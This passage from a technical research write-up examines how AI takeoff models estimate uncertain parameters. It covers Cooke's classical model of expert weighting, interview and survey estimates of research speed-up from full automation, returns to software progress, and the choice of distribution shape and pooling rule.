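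Suppose Anna answers ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall into her four intervals. Her statistic is 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.89), or about 0.89, and her score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because the counts must be whole numbers. Carla's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside her 90% intervals. Her statistic is 15 and her score is 0.002.

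An expert could get a good calibration score with intervals too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores informativeness:

information = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here q is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. Suppose every answer is a percentage and Anna always says 30, 50 and 70. She puts 5% of her probability in the bottom 30% of the range, 45% in each of the next two 20% intervals, and 5% in the top 30%, which gives a score of 0.55. Narrower intervals score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight.

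| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95%) | Information | Product | Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Carla is the most precise of the three but gets zero weight because her precision was unjustified. Ben's calibration score is less than half of Anna's, but his narrower intervals make up for it.

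Ben's score also shows a weakness of the method, which counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane use the same counts as Ben's for an expert who differed from a perfect scorer only in that four of his medians were exactly right. This lowered his score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading anything into such differences, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so if Ben's intervals had been as wide as Anna's, he would have received half her weight for no good reason. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions, and they recommend at least 15 where time allows.

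### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when both methods were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored both methods on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. On this fairer test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

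Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information. Their distributions were about twice as informative, which outweighed a calibration score only about three quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss of calibration small, since calibration scores often differ between experts by several orders of magnitude. But a takeoff modeller who worries mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

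Earlier critics had found weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the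 combination always looks worse than it is. This is a good reply to Clemen's test, and it makes the 26 wins more impressive, because leaving out a fifth of the questions probably introduces some of the same bias.

The result depends on how many of the questions are used to set the weights. With only 20%, performance weights won in 19 of 33 studies, which is compatible with chance. Cooke also invented the method he was testing, just as O'Hagan helped to develop SHELF. Direct comparisons of the two methods are rare. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) found that Cooke's model did better on one scoring rule and SHELF on two others, so neither was clearly better.

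Performance weights help most when a panel's best expert is statistically accurate. In Colson and Cooke's data, they beat equal weights by an average factor of 1.54 on such panels, but by only 1.14 on panels where even the best expert failed the test of statistical accuracy.

### Why takeoff is a hard case

Good seed questions closely resemble the target. When Colson and colleagues asked experts to project rates of antibiotic resistance, their seed questions concerned the same rates in earlier years. Fully automated AI research has no earlier years to ask about, so a facilitator could instead ask how far the training computation needed for a given score will fall by next summer, or how much a new coding tool will speed up programmers in a forthcoming trial. Hanea and Nane call these adjacent questions. They say researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate from one subject to another,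 and they see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to a different type.

An expert might predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still have no idea whether a thousand times more researchers would run short of computing power. Seed questions could still reveal which experts give intervals that are far too narrow, a fault that may well carry over from one subject to another. That would justify asking such questions and showing experts their results, but it's weaker support for giving one expert ten times another's weight on a question about full automation.

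Choosing the panel is also difficult. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours subject knowledge over training in probability, which facilitators can teach more easily. But few people know how research works inside a leading AI company, and their employers may not let them discuss it. The panel can be small, since some of the studies Colson and Cooke analysed had only four experts. But even insiders have never seen a laboratory without human researchers. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which experts have a basis for informed predictions from topics on which nobody does, and the speed-up from full automation may belong to the second group.

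Some parts of the question are easier to answer. An engineer can estimate what share of her team's experiments would still be useful at a tenth of the size, or how long a typical project waits for chips. A modeller can combine these answers in an equation, but the result then depends on the equation being right.

Most people who know enough to answer also have a stake in the answer. Soares and colleagues warn that experts invested in an outcome may favour evidence that fits their existing views, or overestimate the chance of the result they want. Employees of AI companies often own shares, and independent forecasters have published predictions to defend. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because an employee might exaggerate the speed-up to make the company look valuable or play it down to avoid regulation. A facilitator can recruit experts with different interests and ask them to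 declare those interests, but has no formula for correcting the bias.

Many of the experts have also read the same few estimates of r, so ten similar answers may all rest on one paper. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts is only as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts can't raise that figure above 2. Recruiting through personal contacts can make the overlap worse. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which used the IDEA protocol on a topic that included AI, found some of its 33 participants by asking those already recruited to suggest others, though it also aimed for a balance of disciplines. If experts give written reasons, the facilitator can see which of them relied on the same estimate and ask what they would have said without it.

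## Parameters that rest mainly on guesswork

Takeoff modellers have mostly estimated their least certain parameters informally, by interviewing a few researchers, polling friends and colleagues, and choosing the remaining numbers themselves.

### Five researchers on the speed-up from full automation

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers about a company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and think the group best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

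They asked how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. They also asked about four sources of speed: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips. The last column of the table gives the product of each person's four answers.

| Researcher | Answer about overall progress | Implied speed-up | Product of the four sources |
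|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 to 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 | Partly answered in words |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 | Partly answered in words |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden summarise the overall answers as a range of 2 to 20 with a geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) of 5. Leaving out Researcher 3 alone would lower the mean to about 3.6.

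The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3 as the company moved on to harder improvements, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. Davidson and Houlden want the speed-up just after full automation, so the three-year answers are the most relevant. Only three researchers gave a three-year answer, and they said 1.5, 3 and 10.

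The source-by-source answers have a geometric mean of 14, but there is little reason to prefer this figure. Forethought defined most of these speed-ups as time saved on the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them exaggerates the effect on the whole project. The sources also overlap. One researcher counted a misguided research question as a kind of bug, and better experimental design would prevent that too. Researcher 3's answers again pull the average up, while Researcher 5's four answers multiply to only about half of the lowest overall estimate that researcher gave.

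Both averages describe overall AI progress, but Davidson and Houlden need a figure for software alone. They assume that software and computation have each produced half of recent progress. Software on its own would then have to improve 10 times as fast as it does now to make overall progress 5 times as fast, so they double both averages, to 10 and 28.

This conversion doesn't quite fit the interviews, because the interviewers said that computation would keep growing at its recent rate. Computation would still supply its usual half, and software would need to run only 9 or 27 times as fast. That difference is small, but the growing supply of chips would also let researchers run more experiments every year. The supply of chips is fixed in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, so the interview answers are probably too high for it.

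### A factor of 21 from a Slack poll

Davidson and Houlden took another estimate, 21, from the research behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) considered a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast. They asked how much the researchers would be slowed down if the company got no new chips, which would leave each of them with only a thirtieth as much computation for each hour's worth of work.

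Six AI safety researchers had answered a similar question in an informal Slack poll. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of their computation, and individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at the leading companies depend more on computation, so they lowered the figure to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the computation to a thirtieth and got 22%. Multiplying a thirtyfold speed by 22% efficiency gives a factor of about 7.

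The company would also have 30 times as many researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what the extra people could do, such as watching experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. They guessed that this would add another factor of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. Multiplying 7 by 3 gives 21.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary table attributes the adjusted figure of 40% to "a survey", though the survey's median was 60%. Davidson and Houlden write that the researchers expected to be 40% *slower*, which matches the survey but not the calculation behind the factor of 21. If each tenfold cut in computation reduces the pace to 60%, a thirtieth of the computation reduces it to 47%, and the final factor is about 42. So the adjustment, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data, halves the result.

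It may also be too small. If computation has two thirds of the weight in research effort, as OpenAI's budget suggests, thinking 30 times as fast on the same chips raises research effort by a factor of about 3 rather than 7.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed the ways AI would help and guessed a factor for each. For AI that automates only coding, they got 5.8 and rounded it down to 5. For AI as good as the best human researcher, the guesses multiplied to 417, which they felt was too high. They chose 25 instead because two other methods gave 26 and 24.

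Both methods use a factor of 2.5 for the effect of raising every researcher to the level of the best, which comes from a survey of eight people. The 26 also includes a guess, described in the source as a wild one, about how much research would suffer if the AI researchers were mostly copies of one another. Without that guess, the figure would be about 52 and the two methods would no longer agree.

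### Settling on 2 to 32

Davidson and Houlden made another estimate from a formula. They gave research labour and computation equal weights and set λ at 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for that value. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. They didn't apply λ to the gain from thinking faster, because one person working faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Thinking 30 times faster therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives about 15. With two thirds of the weight on computation, the same calculation gives about 6.

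They chose a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, based on estimates of 10, 28, 21 and 15 and the AI 2027 figures of 5 and 417. Every estimate except the 5 is above that median. They deliberately went low because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. That is a sensible reason for a discount, but they had no way to calculate its size.

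The answer also depends on the definition of full automation. They considered definitions from a 10-fold to a 100,000-fold increase in research labour before settling on 900-fold. Their exponents imply a speed-up of 2 for a 10-fold increase and 32 for a 100,000-fold one, if all the extra labour comes from additional researchers working in parallel. So two experts could give answers at opposite ends of the range just because they had different definitions in mind.

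### How much further software can improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first automate AI research, software will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits. To get this range, they first compared AI training with human learning, then compared human learning with the best that might be possible.

A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 30 years of learning takes about 10^24. They assume that a company will train the first fully automated researcher with 10^28 operations, which is four orders of magnitude more. They use a range of two to six orders of magnitude because both figures are uncertain.

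For the second stage they listed ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more time on relevant material | At least 3 to 10 times | Evidence: people study for at most about 8 hours a day |
| Higher-quality material | At least 3 times, plausibly 300 | Some evidence that good teaching helps; size guessed |
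| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Evidence that the constraints exist; size guessed |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from IQ differences |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Faster communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

They also think that people learn from too little data for the size of their brains. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years if it processes one a second. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable value. If each synapse counts as one adjustable value, a brain gets far less data than the rule calls for, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

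Together, these gains came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of that range to 10 because it seemed extremely high to them and they suspected they had counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first stage gives a total of 6 to 16.

Adding the ranges this way assumes that the low values all occur together, and likewise the high ones. If the errors in the two stages were independent, the combined range would be narrower, about 7 to 15. But each range is a guess and could easily be too narrow, so there is no good reason for narrowing the total.

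Past efficiency gains are little help in estimating this parameter. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training a model equal to GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and say that Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Their range therefore extends far beyond any gain researchers have observed. The GPT-2 figure also measures how far a company can cut computation while keeping ability fixed, whereas Davidson and Houlden are estimating how far ability can rise with computation fixed. They think there is much more room for the second kind of improvement. Cuts in computation eventually reach a limit, since no algorithm could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output.

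They convert the range to years by assuming that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of progress at today's pace.

### The gap between partial and full automation

One parameter in Davidson's 2023 model is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He gave it a distribution from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude, with the highest probability near 4.

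For the upper end, he used an earlier estimate that training human-level AI would take about 10^35 operations. The largest models of the time had used about 10^24, so the gap to human-level AI was less than 12 orders of magnitude. He thought those models were still far from being able to do 20% of jobs, so he subtracted 3 orders of magnitude.

Comparing people suggests a much smaller gap. The brains of more and less able people differ in size and number of neurons by less than a factor of ten, and a less able person can perhaps do 20% of jobs. But human differences may be a poor guide, because AI systems have an unusual mix of strengths and could already write fluent essays that many people couldn't. He also compared GPT-3 with GPT-4. They are about two orders of magnitude apart, and the improvement between them seemed smaller than the step from 20% of jobs to all of them, which suggests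 a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.

These comparisons provide little evidence for any particular value between 2 and 9, so the peak near 4 is Davidson's own judgement. With tenfold growth each year, the gap would take four years to cross if it is 4 orders of magnitude and nine years if it is 9, without any help from AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated similar gaps in years of human work. They asked how long human researchers, with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI, would need to get from AI that can do all the coding to AI that matches the best human researcher. They gave a 15% chance that it would take no time, because the first system to automate coding might already be good enough. They gave a 25% chance to about two years, which would be enough if developers only need new training tasks, and a 60% chance to about five years, which would be needed if those tasks take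 much more computation or the remaining problems need new science.

They used a formula for the next gap, to AI far better than any human researcher. They assumed that about 10 years of research would produce AI as good as a company's median researcher and 5 more would produce AI as good as its best, so cumulative research would grow by a factor of 1.5 between the two. They defined the next gap as twice as large as this one, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

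If the earlier step takes 10 years instead of 5, the same formula gives 60 years. Their 80% interval for the gap, 2.3 to 380 years, reflects this sensitivity. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 11.5 years, with an upper end of only 27 years.

### Research taste

The AI Futures group replaced this method in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In the newer model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. With a fixed supply of chips, taste is the main thing left to improve once AI has automated all coding.

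If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, the law of motion gives a growth rate proportional to A^(m−β). Better taste alone can then keep progress accelerating if m is greater than β.

The group calculates m from two quantities. One is how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median researcher. For the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed an overall speedup of 4 times before seeing the answers.

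The other quantity is how quickly AI research taste rises through the human range as effective compute grows. Nobody has historical data on AI research taste, so the group looked at how quickly AI systems passed through the human range on various other measures.

In an invented example, the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.25 times as much from each experiment, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by 1.48. With a β of 0.25, progress slows down if AI gains one standard deviation for every tenfold rise in effective compute (m = 0.17) and accelerates if it gains two (m = 0.34).

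The calculation also assumes that every standard deviation is worth the same factor, even above the best human. The group checked this with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied roughly equal factors near the top of the human range and across its upper half, but it warned against giving such a small survey much weight. The respondents also had no experience of researchers better than the best human, where the assumption matters most for a takeoff model. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than top humans, mainly because they saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns among the best researchers.

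Researchers have begun to measure models' research judgement directly. Baig, Joren and Benton built a test called TASTE, in which a model sees pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one it thinks experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that experienced researchers would get 77% right. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60%, and the weakest did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could easily move a score by five percentage points. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, while the group's parameter concerns how much progress an experiment produces, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score.

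### What people say about today's tools

One could try to extrapolate from how much AI already helps researchers, though much of the evidence comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. For example, respondents to METR's May 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported roughly 4 times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing that model's abilities and risks.

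METR compared such impressions with measurements in a randomised trial in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. The AI Futures group cites the trial as evidence that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

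The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.8). Applying the same correction to the later surveys would lower the estimates of 1.4–2 times to 0.9–1.3, and Anthropic's 4 to about 2.7. This is only an illustration, because the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025 and nobody knows whether people still misjudge them by the same factor. METR has found it hard to repeat the trial with newer tools because some developers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, leaving them out understates how useful it is.

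Even an accurate figure for how much AI helps with a task would be weak evidence about the pace of research. Researchers told Epoch AI that engineering work such as coding and debugging takes more time than forming hypotheses and planning. If coding takes half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments and thinking about the results take the rest, coding four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, unless the team changed how it worked.

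Teams would probably change how they work if coding were automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 5 for automated coding assumes that code gets written about 100 times as fast, and that companies respond by concentrating their chips on the most valuable project and running smaller experiments. A survey of people using today's tools can't show how large those adjustments would be.

A company's progress also rises by less than its research labour. If AI made every researcher four times as productive, and computation had two thirds of the weight in research effort, effort would rise by a factor of 1.6. With λ at 0.6, algorithmic progress would then be only about 1.3 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, the overall pace would rise by about 16%. Someone at the company could therefore report a fourfold gain in good faith even though its models were improving only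 slightly faster than before.

Tests of what AI can do leave the same question open. METR (2025) notes that researchers have made some progress in measuring AI's ability to do AI research but still disagree significantly about what the measurements imply. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from high-quality studies, repeated every six months, of how much AI speeds up coding. He wrote in December 2025 that such data didn't exist, and that if it became available he would at least re-estimate the model's parameters.

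## Turning estimates into distributions and combining data with judgement

To run a Monte Carlo simulation, a modeller has to turn historical estimates, objections to them and expert opinions into one probability distribution for each parameter. She has to choose a range, a shape for the distribution within that range, and a rule for merging sources that disagree. The choice of shape alone can change the probability that r exceeds 1 by more than 20 percentage points.

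### One range, several shapes

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the point of full automation. They use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios. The top of the range is 9 times the bottom and 3.6 times the threshold of 1, so

P(r > 1) = ln 3.6 / ln 9 = 1.28 / 2.20 = 58%

The median is the value that splits the range into two equal ratios, √(0.4 × 3.6) = 1.2.

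A uniform distribution instead gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. The range is 3.2 wide, and 2.6 of that lies above 1, so the probability of a value above 1 rises to 2.6/3.2, or 81%. The median moves to the midpoint, 2.0.

A modeller who doubts that r must lie inside the range might instead treat 0.4 and 3.6 as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution. The median is again 1.2, and each limit is a factor of 3 from it, or 1.10 in natural logarithms. In a normal distribution these percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median, so the standard deviation of ln r is 1.10/1.645, or 0.67. The threshold of 1 is 0.18 below the median on the log scale, or 0.27 standard deviations, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is 61%.

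| Distribution | Median of r | r above 1 | r above 2 | r above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Log-normal, with 0.4 to 3.6 as its 90% interval | 1.2 | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Uniform in r, 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% | 50% | 0% |
| Uniform in 1/r, over the same range | 0.72 | 33% | 10% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that a uniform distribution isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the parameter is expressed. The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, but a modeller could instead use 1/r, the number of doublings of effort it takes to double efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses 1/r. Each doubling time in it equals the previous one multiplied by 2 to the power p(1/r − 1), where p measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour. Someone who claims to know only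 the range would give r > 1 a probability of 81% if she puts a uniform distribution on r, and 33% if she puts it on 1/r.

The log-uniform distribution gives 58% either way, because taking the reciprocal only reverses the sign of the logarithm. This is a good reason to describe uncertainty about r on a logarithmic scale, but whether the distribution should be flat or bell-shaped depends on where the range came from.

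### How 1.4 became 1.2

Davidson and Houlden began with the historical estimate for computer vision, about 1.4, and adjusted it five times.

| Step | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | – | 1.4 | Data |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Judgement between two indirect measurements |
| Post-training improves too | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
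| Computation for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured rates, with a judgement about why they differ |
| Software gets closer to its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Calculation from a guessed distance |

The doubling in the second row comes from their definition of software progress. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. They estimate that the extra capability from doubling training efficiency is worth two such doublings. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect a large effect: even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill point out that if the thing being improved is intelligence,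 it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it as the measure of output would lower r.

Davidson and Houlden offer no calculation for the factor of 1.45. Their correction for computation is also a judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with their simulation, which gives labour and computation equal weight. Under that formula, part of the historical progress came from growing computation. Since computation grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, the correction should at least halve r. The chain would then end at 0.8 or lower. They argue that researchers couldn't run many more near-frontier experiments than before, in which case the historical estimate needs less correction.

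The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of efficiency doubling times from two studies of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured progress towards a fixed level of performance, found 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware. But Epoch AI's explanation, that an easy fixed target makes algorithms seem to matter less, could account for some of the gap, in which case the cut is too large.

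For the last step, they assume that software is about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches them. That lowers r by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress. They expect about three orders of magnitude by 2030, so they subtract 0.5. The same calculation would give an r of 0.85 if the limits were 6 orders of magnitude away, and 1.4 if they were 16 away. They consider both distances possible, so whether the median is above or below 1 depends on a guess about how far software can improve.

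The final value of r is close to the starting value only because large adjustments cancel. The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones by 0.3.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Davidson and Houlden consider the computer vision estimate the best in quality, while Erdil and colleagues say the best data come from computer chess. The same adjustments reduce the chess estimate from 0.825 to 0.7. With bounds a factor of 3 either side, the probability that r exceeds 1 would then be 34%. The later estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to 1.6, and the same bounds would give a probability of 72%.

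### Where the factor of three comes from

Davidson and Houlden set the bounds at one third and three times the median without deriving them. One can check whether this range is wide enough by adding up the errors.

The computer vision estimate has a 90% credible interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 in ln r. Suppose each of the five adjustments has an independent error of about 30%, or 0.26 in logarithms. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is

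√(0.33² + 5 × 0.26²) = 0.67

This is the same as the standard deviation of the log-normal distribution in the first table. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 is therefore about right as a 90% interval if the typical error in each adjustment is no more than 30%. If the typical error is 50%, the interval runs from 0.25 to 5.9. A typical error of 50% doesn't seem excessive for factors chosen with little or no data.

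The calculation also supports a bell-shaped distribution over a flat one. When several uncertain factors are multiplied, a result near the edge of the range requires most of the errors to be in the same direction, so such results should be less common than those near the middle. Switching to the bell shape raises the chance that r exceeds 1 only from 58% to 61%. It matters more for extreme outcomes, which the log-uniform distribution rules out.

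Davidson and Houlden also ran a check that counted only improvements that let a company run more copies of the same AI, which avoids the speculative step of converting capability into extra researchers. They first reduced the 1.4 to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs by a factor of only two to four. Then they raised it to between 1 and 2 to include techniques such as distillation and storing a model's numbers at lower precision. They concluded that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

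But this check leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main calculation. If those adjustments apply to capability and efficiency together, they should also apply to efficiency alone, and they would reduce its range from 1–2 to roughly 0.3–0.6. The median of 1.2 therefore depends heavily on the factor of 2 for capability.

### GATE's default

Epoch AI's *GATE* model takes its value from the same research with far less adjustment. It uses returns of about 1.25, which it describes as typical of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied. It takes λ from the chess program, at 0.4, and divides to get β:

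β = 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32

This combines an exponent from one field with a ratio from several. The resulting β is lower than the original study's central estimate for any software field, the lowest of which is 0.476, for chess. A low β with a low λ can still give a reasonable ratio, but the combination also makes progress respond slowly to any change in effort.

GATE then allows about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in β rather than r, and its parameter table lists a range from 0.1 to 1. With λ fixed at 0.4, this means r ranges from 0.4 to 4, almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's range. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because their r includes gains in capability and the effect of approaching limits, while GATE represents the limits of software with a separate cap.

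The range comes without a distribution, so users who want the probability that r exceeds 1 have to choose one. If β is uniform between 0.1 and 1, the probability is 33%, because r exceeds 1 only when β is below 0.4. It is 60% if β is log-uniform over the same range, and 83% if r is uniform between 0.4 and 4.

It is also easy to misread r from GATE's settings, because the model measures research effort in dollars. Its calibration assumes that 1% more spending buys only 0.35% more research labour, so it multiplies λ by 0.35 to get 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by β gives 0.44, which looks like a pessimistic estimate of r but describes returns to spending rather than labour. The parameter table lists the default as 0.0625 instead of 0.14, apparently by mistake, since only 0.14 reproduces the model's default for the overall pace of software progress.

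Epoch AI states in its documentation that GATE's forecasts are conditional on the chosen assumptions and aren't the organisation's own predictions. So the 1.25 is a starting point for users, not Epoch AI's considered estimate of r after full automation.

### Merging two sources

Before merging estimates, a modeller has to check that they describe the same quantity. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 equals the lowest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues quote for AI research. But Davidson and Houlden's figure is a forecast for a company with a fixed stock of chips, while the estimate Chan and colleagues quote is a historical figure from years when computation was growing.

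Some evidence can't be pooled with estimates of r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after machines outperform people at every task. This forecast bears on the same debate, but it concerns technology in general, and no formula converts it into a value of r.

Suppose two sources estimate the same r. A historical analysis gives a median of 1.4, and an expert panel gives a median of 0.7. Both distributions are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 in ln r, so their 90% intervals are 0.62 to 3.2 and 0.31 to 1.6. The numbers are invented, but real estimates disagree by at least this much.

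In Bayesian updating, the modeller takes the panel's distribution as the prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the historical data. For log-normal curves, this means averaging the two values of ln r, weighted by precision (1 divided by the squared standard deviation). Each source has a precision of 1/0.5², or 4, so the weights are equal and the new median is √(1.4 × 0.7), or 0.99. The precisions add up to 8, so the new standard deviation is 1/√8, or 0.35.

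Logarithmic pooling also multiplies the densities, but first raises each to the power of its weight, and the weights must add up to 1. With weights of ½, the combined precision is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. The median is again 0.99 and the standard deviation stays at 0.5.

Linear pooling averages the densities instead of multiplying them, which is like tossing a coin to choose a source and then drawing r from it. The median is again 0.99, but the spread includes the disagreement between the sources as well as the uncertainty within each. On a log scale, the sources' medians are each 0.35 from the midpoint, so the standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.35²), or about 0.6.

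| Method | Median | Standard deviation of ln r | 90% interval for r | r above 1 | r above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating, independent sources | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.55 to 1.8 | 49% | 2% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 to 2.3 | 49% | 8% |
| Linear pooling | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 49% | 13% |

Any of these methods would do here for judging whether r exceeds 1. The choice matters more for very fast acceleration, because the probability that r exceeds 2 is more than five times as high under linear pooling as under Bayesian updating.

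The right method depends on why the sources differ. If the historical analysis and the panel relied on separate evidence, their errors should partly cancel, and the narrow Bayesian result is justified. If they relied on much the same evidence but interpreted it differently, combining them adds no information that would narrow the distribution, and logarithmic pooling gives a compromise. Linear pooling suits a disagreement in which one side is probably right and the other wrong, for example about whether computation limits research, because a value halfway between their estimates might be the least likely.

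The errors of two sources are often partly correlated. If each source has a standard deviation of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is 0.5 × √((1 + ρ)/2). That gives 0.35 for independent sources, 0.43 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.5 for perfectly correlated sources. A modeller who can only guess at the correlation can try several values and report how much the result changes.

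The weights can differ to reflect the quality of the data or the experts' scores on test questions. Logarithmic pooling is convenient when new data arrive, because updating each source and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. With linear pooling and fixed weights, the order generally matters.

### When the expert has already read the data

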